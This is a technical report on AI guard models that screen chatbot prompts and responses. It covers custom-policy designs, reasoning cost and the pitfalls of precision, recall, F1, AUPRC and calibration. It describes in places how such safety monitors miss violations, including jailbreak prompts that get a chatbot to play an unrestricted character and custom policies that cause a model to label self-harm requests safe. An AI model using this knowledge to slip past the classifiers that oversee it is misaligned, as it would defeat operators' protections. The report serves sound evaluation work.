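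An operator can put several policies in one input, but OpenAI found that each added policy caused a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test that counted an item as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy supplied. The 120b model did this for 46.3% of items and the 20b model for 43.6%. Accuracy on a single policy could be much higher. If the test had ten policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right for only 48% of items. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy remains unknown.

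The written reasoning can help operators work out why a request was blocked, but it isn't a reliable record of which rules the model applied. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including wording that does not reflect the supplied policy.

OpenAI says that a well-trained conventional classifier can still do better, and that the reasoning is slow and uses a lot of compute. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total compute. To avoid delaying users, OpenAI sometimes runs its internal tool asynchronously, so the user gets the answer without waiting and the company intervenes afterwards if necessary. That would not suit the games company very well, because Leo might read the invitation before the verdict arrived.

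OpenAI considers the method most useful when a harm is new or changing, when the distinctions are too fine for a small classifier, when the operator has few labelled examples, or when a good explanation matters more than speed. The offline rule meets the first three conditions at launch. A year of reviewed requests might give the company enough labels to train a conventional classifier instead.

### What the reasoning costs, and when it helps

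Written reasoning is slow because a language model generates one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network. The model can process input tokens in parallel, so a 500-token explanation adds far more delay than a 500-token policy.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, compared direct answers with written reasoning using Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, on two tests where each item came with its own list of rules. The model took an average of 238 milliseconds per item when it answered directly and 8,383 milliseconds, about 35 times as long, when it wrote out its reasoning. Reasoning raised average F1, a score that rewards catching violations and avoiding false alarms, from 49% to 65%, but few people would wait eight seconds for a chatbot to begin answering.

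NVIDIA's newest model in this group, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, released in June 2026, lets the operator turn reasoning on or off. It has 4 billion parameters and can use either NVIDIA's own taxonomy or a policy written by the operator. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) compares the two modes on nine sets of custom rules. Reasoning raised the score on five, lowered it on three and made no difference on one. The score rose from 0.72 to 0.83 on rules for game development and fell from 0.86 to 0.73 on rules for film production. NVIDIA doesn't name the metric or give the size of each set, so some of these differences may be noise. Operators may want to test both modes on their own rules before turning reasoning on, since it is slower.

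The card also gives an example of a custom policy changing a verdict. NVIDIA says a user's request for guidance on taking supplements to lower cholesterol is unsafe under the default taxonomy but safe under a policy that allows general questions about health and diet.

### Keeping the policy but writing less

Several research groups have tried to get the benefit of reasoning while generating less text. DynaGuard (2025) takes a list of rules in its input and was an early attempt to train a guard model specifically on rules that vary from one item to the next. Li and colleagues, who were presenting a competing model, found that the version with 4 billion parameters took 232 milliseconds per item, about as long as Qwen3-4B without reasoning. They describe DynaGuard as fast but brittle, partly because its verdicts often stayed the same after they removed the relevant rule.

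Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gives its verdict before its reasoning, the reverse of the usual order. The first token it generates is a risk category, and the probability of that token serves as a score. Operators can set a separate score threshold for each category. They can also stop generation after the first token or let the model continue with an explanation. Because the explanation comes after the verdict, it cannot improve the verdict at run time and is mainly useful to a person reviewing the decision later.

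The model learned the definitions of its 28 built-in categories in training, so the input gives only their names. An operator can add categories and widen or narrow existing ones. The games company could add "offline meetings" and widen "personal privacy" to include questions about schools. Only the larger version, with 8 billion parameters, was trained to handle these changes, not the version with 0.6 billion.

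Alibaba built the training data by having another model write rules that either kept or reversed the original verdict on a text. A harmless message might be paired with a new rule that bans it, or with one that bans only something similar. The same message could then have different correct labels, as in Llama Guard's training when Meta removed a violated category, but Alibaba's method also changes the content of the rules.

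In Alibaba's own tests, adding a rule worked better than changing one. With new rules for an online shop, YuFeng-XGuard reached an F1 of 0.91. Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, scored 0.92 with written reasoning and 0.49 without it, so YuFeng-XGuard's special training achieved nearly as much as the reasoning did. When the rules widened or narrowed existing categories, YuFeng-XGuard's F1 was 0.75, and about a third of the items it flagged were not violations. If that result holds more widely, the games company should write a separate rule about schools rather than stretch its privacy rule.

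Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) handles images as well as text and has three modes. The fast mode gives a verdict and a category immediately. The slow mode checks the supplied rules one by one before answering. The hybrid mode gives a quick verdict first and reasons further only if that verdict is uncertain. It could therefore give an immediate verdict on the skate park request and spend longer checking the one about Leeds.

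A quick first answer can bias the reasoning that follows it, because the model generates every later token with that answer in the text. The developers tried to reduce this bias by leaving the first token out of the updates during reinforcement learning. In tests where the rules changed, the slow mode was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model that also takes images.

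Li and colleagues went further and replaced most of the written reasoning with numbers. Normally, a language model turns its internal state, a long list of numbers, into a word at each step and takes that word as its next input. Their model, LPG, instead passes the internal state through a learned transformation and uses the result as the next input. They call each of these steps a latent token. LPG uses four latent tokens for the user's intent and six for which rules apply, then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3".

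These ten steps need their own training, because otherwise nothing would make the numbers represent reasoning about rules. The researchers first trained a teacher model that writes out its reasoning in full. They then trained LPG to match the teacher's internal state at the start of the verdict, and to carry enough information in its latent tokens to reconstruct a summary of the teacher's reasoning. Without training to match the teacher's state, accuracy on one test fell by almost 20 percentage points.

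On DynaBench, a set of difficult items with an average of 14 rules each, the results were:

| Version | Accuracy | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| No latent tokens | 68.1% | Not given |
| Ten latent tokens | 72.2% | 871 ms |
| Full written reasoning | 73.1% | About 4,200 ms |

LPG kept most of the gain from reasoning with about a fifth of the delay. Its advantage over other guard models is less clear. The larger DynaGuard model scored 71.8% on the same items, almost as high as LPG. LPG had a much bigger lead on a second benchmark, GuardSet-X, but its developers had trained it on other items from that benchmark. One drawback of this method is that operators can see which rule LPG cited but not why.

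### Looking up the rule in a longer document

A company with a hundred pages of community standards may not want to condense them into 500 tokens. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses general-purpose models with a search step instead of training a guard model. The system cuts the policy documents into passages and retrieves those closest in meaning to the response it is checking. One instance of the model then generates an argument that the response is harmful, and another generates an argument that it is acceptable. After two rounds by default, a third instance acts as judge, so each item takes five model runs.

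The judge gives the response two ratings from 1 to 3, one for how seriously it breaks the rules and one for how likely it is to cause real harm. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe. This works better for dangerous content than for a company's own rules. A friendly invitation to the skate park might get a 3 for breaking the rules but only a 1 for harm, which would make it borderline even though the company's rule forbids it outright.

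The search step can also miss the relevant rule. The invitation to the skate park may not resemble a passage headed "off-platform contact" closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and the remaining steps would then run without that rule. Splitting a document can also separate a rule from its exceptions. A policy short enough to include whole in the input avoids both problems.

To test how well CourtGuard adapts, Suleymanov and colleagues replaced its safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and had it judge 100 edits. It judged 90 correctly, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, while the general model gpt-oss-20b judged 86 correctly. The four-edit difference is too small to establish that CourtGuard's search and debate helped, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b matched it with a single run. In a second test, a legal expert agreed with CourtGuard on 31 of 33 privacy and copyright cases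 (93.9%). However, the expert reviewed CourtGuard's reasoning and verdicts, which makes agreement more likely than if the expert had decided the cases independently.

The second round of debate had mixed results too. On a set of human-labelled responses, it raised F1 from 0.861 to 0.895 with Llama-3-70B but lowered it from 0.904 to 0.900 with gpt-oss-20b. Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge the added delay and report that less capable models sometimes produce output that the software cannot parse.

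### Which models are meant for custom rules?

Sources disagree about which guard models let operators set their own policy, because a model can accept new policy text without having been trained to follow it. OpenAI describes both Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as "prebaked", with fixed definitions of unsafe content. Artificial Analysis groups ShieldGemma with gpt-oss-safeguard and Granite Guardian 4.1 as models that take the operator's own policy. Li and colleagues list Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma among the models that cannot adapt to custom policies. That claim is too strong, since operators can edit the policy text in both, but the edits may not work well.

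The newer models Shieldstral, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety and Granite Guardian 4.1 are designed to accept custom rules. An earlier NVIDIA model also had this feature, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* presents it as a guard for policies that users supply. NVIDIA has since deprecated the hosted version of that earlier model, according to its *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b*, and the 3.5 model takes over the custom-policy feature.

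Guard models also differ in whether a custom rule adds to the built-in taxonomy or replaces it. YuFeng-XGuard keeps its 28 categories and adds the new rule to them. SingGuard enforces only the rules in the active policy, so it may label any other risk as safe. NVIDIA's sample policy for Nemotron 3.5 includes an instruction to ignore any policies the model has already learned. If the games company gave SingGuard or Nemotron 3.5 only its rule on offline meetings, the model could label a request for help with self-harm as safe.

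## What do precision, recall, F1 and AUPRC tell us about a guard model?

To test a guard model, researchers run it on prompts or responses that people have labelled safe or unsafe and compare its classifications with the labels. Most published scores are calculated from four counts: the unsafe items the model flags (hits), the unsafe items it misses, the safe items it flags (false alarms) and the safe items it does not flag.

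Suppose a guard model is tested on 5,083 prompts, of which 356 (7%) are unsafe, and it flags 80% of the unsafe prompts and 5% of the safe ones. The share of unsafe prompts is about the same as in ToxicChat, a dataset of real prompts to chatbots.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 285 | 71 | 356 |
| Safe | 236 | 4,491 | 4,727 |
| Total | 521 | 4,562 | 5,083 |

```
recall              = hits / unsafe items       = 285 / 356   = 0.80
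false positive rate = false alarms / safe items = 236 / 4,727 = 0.05
precision           = hits / flagged items      = 285 / 521   = 0.55
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)            = 0.65
```

A precision of 0.55 means that nearly half of the prompts this model flags are harmless. The set has 13 safe prompts for every unsafe one, so the 5% of safe prompts that the model wrongly flags are almost as numerous as the 80% of unsafe prompts that it correctly flags. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, would hide this problem, because the model scores 94% and a program that never flagged anything would score 93%.

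F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. When Inan and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service on Meta's own test prompts, the service had a precision of 0.874 and a recall of 0.250. The ordinary average of those numbers is 0.56, but F1 is 0.39.

Two models with nearly the same F1 can behave very differently. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of IBM's Granite Guardian on rules for messaging platforms. The 3B version had an F1 of 71.1% and recall of 81.6%, while the 5B version had an F1 of 69.5% and recall of 65.5%. These figures imply precision of about 63% for the 3B version and 74% for the 5B. If half of the items were safe, as the paper aimed for, the 3B version flagged about 48% of the safe items and the 5B version about 23%.

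### The share of unsafe items changes the score

Recall is a proportion of the unsafe items, and the false positive rate is a proportion of the safe ones, so neither changes just because a dataset contains more of one kind. Precision mixes the two groups. If *s* is the share of items that are unsafe, then:

```
precision = s × recall / (s × recall + (1 − s) × false positive rate)
```

The table applies this to the same guard model, with recall still at 0.80 and the false positive rate at 0.05. The last column gives the F1 of a program that flags everything.

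| Share unsafe | Precision | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 7% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 31% | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 68% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The share of unsafe items varies widely across real test sets. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) lists it as 7.2% for ToxicChat, 30.9% for OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% for NVIDIA's Aegis 1.0. An F1 of 0.80 would be a very good result on ToxicChat, but a program that flagged every item in Aegis 1.0 would score higher than that. F1 scores from datasets with different shares of unsafe items therefore can't be compared directly.

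The share of unsafe examples can also change which of two models has the higher F1. Suppose a second, more cautious model has a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.01. On a half-unsafe set its F1 is 0.75, well below the first model's 0.86. With 7% unsafe, it scores 0.69 and the first model 0.65. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) has a similar case from the detection of AI-generated images, in which a combination of detectors had a false positive rate 9.4 times that of one of the single detectors. If 1% of images were synthetic, the combination's precision would be 0.13, compared with 0.57 for the single detector.

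The formula also works on measured data. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports results for one detector, unrelated to content moderation, on three datasets. Its precision was 1.000 where every item was a true case, 0.910 where 82% were, and 0.183 where 10.5% were. For the third dataset, the formula gives 0.177, close to the measured 0.183, while averaging the first two results gives 0.955.

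That calculation used the recall measured on the third collection, which an operator would not know in advance. Recall and the false positive rate often change when the kind of data changes. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026), on finding design flaws in software workflows, used a model's earlier error rates to predict a precision of 77.9% on a new dataset. On that dataset, the false positive rate rose from 9.5% to 14.9%, and the actual precision was 71.7%. An operator can use the formula for a first estimate, but needs labelled examples from its own product to check that estimate.

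### From one threshold to a curve

All the numbers so far depend on a single threshold for the unsafe score. A precision-recall curve covers every possible threshold. To draw one, sort the items by unsafe score and lower the threshold past one item at a time, calculating precision and recall at each step. Here are six items, three of them unsafe:

| Unsafe score | Label | Recall so far | Precision so far |
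|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Unsafe | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | Safe | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | Unsafe | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | Unsafe | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | Safe | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | Safe | 1.00 | 0.50 |

AUPRC is the area under this curve, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. Six items give only a few points, and the area depends on how one joins them. Average precision uses steps, multiplying each increase in recall by the precision at the new point and adding up the results. The trapezoid method joins neighbouring points with straight lines, usually starting from a precision of 1 at a recall of 0.

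```
average precision = 1/3 × 1.00 + 1/3 × 0.67 + 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.81

trapezoid area    = 1/3 × (1.00 + 1.00)/2
                  + 1/3 × (0.50 + 0.67)/2
                  + 1/3 × (0.67 + 0.75)/2                = 0.76
```

The difference is usually negligible with thousands of items and no tied scores, but it can be very large when many items have the same score. Suppose the model in the worked example returns only "safe" or "unsafe", and someone codes these as 0 and 1 to calculate an AUPRC. The curve then has one real point, at a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.55, and an end point where everything is flagged and precision is 0.07. Average precision is 0.45, but the trapezoid area is 0.68 because the straight line from the starting point passes through high precisions that the model never achieved. Putting the tied items in random order and taking the expected curve gives an area of about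 0.47, much closer to average precision.

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, found the same problem in published software. They gave ten popular tools the output of one classifier, which marked a group of blood cells as a certain type and all other cells as not that type. The tools returned six different AUPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684. In a contest with 13 teams, some calculations ranked one team first and others ranked it last. The researchers estimate that more than 3,000 published studies have used these tools. They recommend avoiding straight lines between tied groups and naming the tool, its version and the method. Scikit-learn, a common Python library, offers both the step method and the straight-line method, so the library's name alone doesn't identify which was used.

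Guard models are prone to ties between scores because many of their scores lie very close to 0 or 1. A harness that rounds scores to two decimals would turn both 0.996 and 0.999 into 1.00.

A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the share of unsafe items, because its precision stays near that share at every threshold. This is 0.07 for the worked example and 0.50 for a dataset that is half unsafe. AUPRC therefore has the same problem as F1 for comparisons between datasets. The first Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.626 on ToxicChat, nearly nine times the random level of about 0.07, and 0.847 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, less than three times the random level of about 0.31.

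AUROC, another common ranking measure, does not depend on the share of unsafe items. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. In the six-item example, this holds for seven of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.78. When unsafe items are rare, AUROC can stay high despite many false alarms. Chen and colleagues consider AUPRC more sensitive in that situation, especially if some of the top-ranked items are safe.

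### Should a guard model be judged by AUPRC or by F1?

Inan and colleagues used AUPRC as their main measure for Llama Guard because it concentrates on the unsafe class and because the precision-recall curve helps users choose a threshold to suit their needs. Using AUPRC also avoids judging a model by a threshold that nobody chose for the task. OpenAI's service, with its F1 of 0.39 at a threshold of 0.5, had an AUPRC of 0.764 on the same kind of test, because it ranked the prompts fairly well even though most of the unsafe ones scored below 0.5.

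Critics say AUPRC overemphasises precision at the expense of recall. It weights every part of the precision-recall curve equally, including parts where the model catches too few violations for any operator to use it. It also doesn't show which point on the curve users will get. Sadhu and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.885 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard on a set of regulatory cases. At its default threshold, the model had a precision of 0.888 but a recall of 0.081, so it missed 92% of the violations.

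This objection matters most for people who use a model without adjusting its threshold. An operator with labelled examples and access to the scores can move the threshold, but many operators don't have that access. Inan and colleagues could not calculate an AUPRC for Azure's service, which returned a severity from 0 to 6, or for GPT-4, which gave no probability, so they used precision, recall and F1 for those two. The comparison was uneven because they tried six thresholds for Azure and kept the best one for the dataset, but left OpenAI's service at 0.5. This may partly explain Azure's higher F1 of 0.623.

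Kang and colleagues rejected AUPRC for their comparison of 19 guard models, partly because several services return no score. They also argued that nobody has shown the token probabilities of guard models to be calibrated. This second reason is weak because AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would not change the result.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 models on 79,331 items and treats recall as the critical measure, arguing that missing harmful content is worse than blocking harmless content. That may be the right priority for some products, but recall alone can't identify a good model, because a program that flags everything has a recall of 1.

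Recall and the false positive rate, both at a stated threshold, are the most useful pair of metrics for an operator. The operator can combine them with the share of unsafe messages expected in their own product to calculate precision and F1. A published F1 does not allow this unless the paper also gives recall and the share of unsafe items in its test data. Kang and colleagues chose recall and the false positive rate along with F1.

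A model can also have a high AUPRC or AUROC and be useless at the threshold an operator needs. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes detectors that separated attacks from ordinary prompts reasonably well overall but did badly when the false positive rate had to be very low. The paper attributes this mainly to poor calibration, which it did not measure directly. Recalibration will not help if the cause is a few harmless prompts with some of the highest scores, because any threshold low enough to catch many attacks will also flag those prompts.

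### F1 for which class, and averaged over what?

The F1 of 0.65 in the worked example is for the unsafe class. If we treat "safe" as the positive class instead, the model's F1 is 0.97, because most prompts are safe and the model lets nearly all of them through. Macro F1 is the simple average of these two scores. Weighted F1 is also an average, but it weights each class's score by the number of items in that class.

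| | Unsafe-class F1 | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the worked example | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| A program that never flags anything | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

A paper could report any of the three numbers in the first row as "F1". *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted F1 because harmless requests are more common in real use and blocking them makes a product worse. That concern is fair, but the false positive rate measures overblocking more directly. When unsafe items are rare, a working guard model scores barely higher on weighted F1 than no guard model at all, as the second row shows.

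Sadhu and colleagues report macro F1 on seven safety datasets, including 81.3% for the guard model WildGuard on ToxicChat. That score is not comparable with another paper's unsafe-class F1, and comparing them would probably make WildGuard look better than it should.

An F1 score averaged over several datasets also depends on how the datasets are weighted. Suppose the model from the worked example runs on a second set of 400 prompts, half of them unsafe, with the same recall and false positive rate. It gets 160 hits, 10 false alarms and 40 misses, for an F1 of 0.86. The plain average of the two F1 scores is 0.76. Pooling all 5,483 prompts and calculating F1 once gives 0.71, because the larger dataset dominates. The plain average gives the 400-prompt dataset as much weight as the 5,083-prompt one, so a few small and unusual datasets can move it a lot.

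Pooling datasets can also distort AUPRC, because it ranks items from different datasets against each other. A model might rank items perfectly within each of two datasets but give much higher scores to everything in one of them. Some safe items from that dataset would then outrank unsafe items from the other, and the pooled AUPRC would fall below 1.

### Resetting the threshold

Many comparisons use a threshold of 0.5 without checking whether it suits the model. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages and cultural contexts, varied the threshold. F1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at about 0.1 and fell at higher thresholds. Changing the threshold made little difference for Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model that flagged too much at most settings.

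The effect can be far larger on unfamiliar kinds of violation. Sadhu and colleagues tested guard models on cases from 20 areas of regulation and company policy. In one case, a firm kept personal data for 400 days when the rule required deletion within 90. Half of the cases were violations. The researchers first tested each model at its normal threshold, then used some of the labelled cases in each area to choose a new threshold and tested it on others, without retraining the model. The table gives F1 averaged over the 20 areas. A labelled pair is one compliant case and one violation.

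| Model | Normal threshold | Reset with ten labelled pairs | Reset with all calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| HarmBench classifier 7B | 0.094 | 0.591 | 0.656 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 |
| General-purpose model as judge, 8B | 0.831 | 0.748 | 0.817 |

Qwen3Guard had been giving violations higher scores than compliant cases all along, but nearly all of its scores were below the threshold. Anyone who read only the first column would conclude that it could not do the task. (Whether its scores reflect the rule or just the sound of the case is a separate matter, which the same audit tested by swapping the rules.)

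Sadhu and colleagues attribute the low scores in the first column mostly to poor thresholds. That seems right for Qwen3Guard, but the case is much weaker for the others. Half of the cases in this data are violating, so flagging every case would give an F1 of 0.67. The HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 stay below that even with all the calibration data, and WildGuard is only slightly above it. The general-purpose model got worse after the reset, particularly with ten pairs, which suggests that calibrating on so few examples can replace a good threshold with a poor one.

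A threshold that works on one set of examples may fail on the next. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested guardrails that compare texts for similarity, using a threshold that produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new kinds of request and document, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%). The new tasks must have differed in a way that affected the guardrail, because bad luck in the first sample can't explain the increase. If the first 192 replies from each model were independent, a true false-alarm rate above about 1.6% would have produced at least one false alarm 95% of the time.

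### Good verdicts with poor probabilities

A guard model is well calibrated if its unsafe score can be read as a probability. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models and found that the lowest average calibration error was 14.4 percentage points on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4 on responses (MD-Judge).

A model can classify well and still be badly calibrated. On prompts built to get around safety measures, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9 points. Most of that error must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied, although Liu and colleagues generally found guard models overconfident. With an F1 that high, at most about 13% of the verdicts can be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts. This may not matter to an operator who only blocks or allows messages, but one who sends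 every verdict with less than 90% confidence to human review would have reviewers checking many correct verdicts.

Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which, unlike temperature scaling, can change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. This method runs the guard model on an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any difference between the probabilities of the two verdicts as bias. The first Llama Guard gives a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of "safe" and 24.5% of "unsafe". The method then divides each later probability by the blank-prompt probability of the same verdict and picks the larger result, which lowers the threshold for "unsafe" from 0.5 to 0.245 without using any labelled examples.

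Contextual calibration works only if a model's answer to a blank prompt is a good guide to its bias. WildGuard assigns a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction lowers its threshold for flagging a prompt to about 0.005, and it flags almost anything. Its calibration error fell from 6.3 to 0.1 points on HarmBench, where all the requests are harmful, but rose from 33.8 to 58.7 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most items are safe. Across the prompt datasets, the correction lowered the average error for most of the models but raised WildGuard's from 14.4 to 24.1.

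### How much of a difference is chance?

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent items, the usual 95% margin is:

```
margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

recall:              1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 356)   = 0.04
false positive rate: 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 4,727) = 0.006
```

In the worked example, the true recall could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. The set has 5,083 prompts, but only the 356 unsafe ones count towards recall. Halving the margin would take four times as many unsafe prompts, or about 20,000 prompts in total if the share of unsafe ones stayed the same. The margin for F1, which reflects uncertainty about both hits and false alarms, is about 0.03 here. If another model had an F1 of 0.67 on a separate sample of this size, the gap of 0.02 could easily be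 chance. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt on the same set could detect smaller differences, because both would be tested on the same easy and hard cases.

Scores for small categories are much less certain. The smallest area in Sadhu and colleagues' regulatory test had 16 pairs of cases. By the same formula, a recall of 0.80 on 16 violations has a margin of about 0.20. The formula assumes that the items are independent. A set with many rewordings of the same few requests contains less information than its size suggests, so its true margin is wider.

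## Which datasets are used, and whose definition of harm do they carry?

Precision, recall and F1 compare a guard model's verdicts with labels that people assigned using a particular definition of harm. A guard model that correctly applies a different definition is marked wrong wherever the two definitions give different labels. The table covers the test sets that appear most often in this report.

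| Dataset | What it tests | What makes an item unsafe | Size and other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation set | Prompt classification | A violation of any category in OpenAI's moderation taxonomy | 1,680 prompts, about 31% unsafe |
| ToxicChat | Prompt classification | Toxicity, by a definition from research on offensive social media posts | 10,166 real prompts, about 7% unsafe; half are for testing |
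| BeaverTails | Response classification | An answer that leaves a risk in place, in any of 14 categories | Annotators agreed on about 82% of safety labels |
| Aegis 1.0 and 2.0 | Prompt classification; 2.0 also tests response classification | A violation of NVIDIA's policy, which is stricter than OpenAI's | About 68% of version 1.0 is unsafe |
| WildGuardTest | Both | Separate labels for a harmful prompt and a harmful response, plus one for refusals | Synthetic and public text, including jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes |
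| XSTest | Both | Harmful intent, whatever the wording | 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts |

### Where the texts and labels come from

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has the most natural prompts. It samples messages that people typed into the online demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between March 30 and April 12, 2023, and keeps only the first message of each conversation. Earlier toxicity datasets came mostly from social media, where people state their views directly, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. One prompt in the toxic group politely asks for an IQ ranking of people by race and contains no offensive word.

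The definition of toxicity still came from a 2019 social media research project on offensive posts. Four of the researchers did the labelling. They agreed on 96% of a trial batch of 720 messages, but two people who each flagged 7% of messages at random would agree on 87% of them.

To save work, the researchers ran most of the dataset's messages through Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, and treated everything below a score of about 0.04 as non-toxic. According to a later summary by Lin and colleagues, people labelled 5,634 of the 10,166 prompts, which leaves 45% labelled by the Perspective filter alone. In the trial batch, the filter missed one of 48 toxic messages, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 11%. Politely worded toxic prompts seem the most likely to be missed. If a guard model correctly flags one of these prompts, that is scored as a false alarm.

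The filter also makes scores harder to compare. Lin and colleagues tested existing detectors only on the human-labelled part of the test set, which contains nearly all the toxic prompts. This raises the toxic share from 7% to about 13%. For a model with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05, that change alone would raise F1 from 0.65 to 0.75. The real effect is probably smaller, because the filtered messages are likely to be the easiest to recognise as safe.

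ToxicChat has a second label for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules, typically by asking it to play a character who can do anything. Lin and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a special kind of toxic prompt, and jailbreaks make up about a quarter of the toxic prompts. If a guard model's policy lists only harms such as violence and hate, no rule covers a request to play such a character, but the model's recall still drops when it lets one through.

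Lin and colleagues also trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. Training on ToxicChat gave an F1 of 72%, while training on six other toxicity datasets combined gave 43%. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in the kind of text, but the datasets also had different labelling rules, which could account for some of it.

The OpenAI moderation set has a separate flag for each category in OpenAI's taxonomy, and a prompt with any flag counts as unsafe. OpenAI's own moderation service has an advantage on this set because, as Inan and colleagues point out, OpenAI trained it on data with the same characteristics.

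BeaverTails comes from a group at Peking University. Its annotators judged each question and answer together and asked whether the answer neutralised any risk in the question, so a request for a bomb recipe followed by a refusal is labelled safe. Suleymanov and colleagues, who compared the rules behind several of these datasets, describe some of its 14 categories, such as controversial political topics, as broad and subjective. The annotators agreed with each other 82% of the time, which limits what it would mean for a guard model to match, say, 95% of the labels.

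WildGuardTest has separate labels for the prompt, the response and any refusal. Researchers who want a single verdict per exchange have to decide how to combine these labels, and they could reasonably do it differently from one another.

XSTest tests for false alarms. Its safe prompts contain alarming words in harmless contexts, such as killing a computer process, and its unsafe prompts are similar in form but ask for something harmful. The false positive rate on the 250 safe prompts is the most informative result. A model that catches all 200 unsafe prompts but also flags 50 safe ones, or one in five, still has an F1 of 0.89. Some papers, including Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) on Alibaba's family of guard models, use XSTest to test response classification instead, so a score "on XSTest" can refer to classifying either prompts or responses.

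### One love scene under two policies

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for an explicit love scene between two married adults, and the chatbot writes it. The response is unsafe under Meta's 2023 policy, which treats erotic content as inappropriate. A site for adult fiction might forbid sexual content only when it involves minors, coercion or real people, in which case the same response would be safe.

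| Policy behind the dataset's labels | Policy the guard model applies | Correct verdict under the model's policy | How the test counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's | Meta's | Unsafe | Hit |
| Meta's | Fiction site's | Safe | Miss |
| Fiction site's | Meta's | Unsafe | False alarm |
| Fiction site's | Fiction site's | Safe | Correctly not flagged |

In the two middle rows, the guard model follows its policy correctly, but the test counts an error. If scenes like this made up a tenth of the unsafe items in a dataset with Meta's labels, a guard model that applied the fiction site's policy perfectly would have a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.95. Someone who saw only the score could not tell these misses from real mistakes.

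A guard model's policy may not match the dataset's, so testers can give the model the dataset's policy for the test. Inan and colleagues did this with Llama Guard, giving it the taxonomies of ToxicChat and the OpenAI set, along with brief descriptions. But brief descriptions leave out many of the decisions that annotators make about borderline cases. Many other tests use the guard model's built-in policy, which makes a mismatch more likely.

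A mismatch can also arise when the labels apply to the wrong part of the exchange. An unsafe prompt can get a safe refusal, so prompt labels cannot be used to measure how well a model classifies responses.

### Strict and loose settings of the same model

Qwen3Guard lets us see directly how much borderline cases matter. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or might be disputed. Strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, while loose mode counts them as safe. The table gives the F1 scores that Qwen Team reports for the 8-billion-parameter version on prompt classification.

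| Dataset | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis 1.0 | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |

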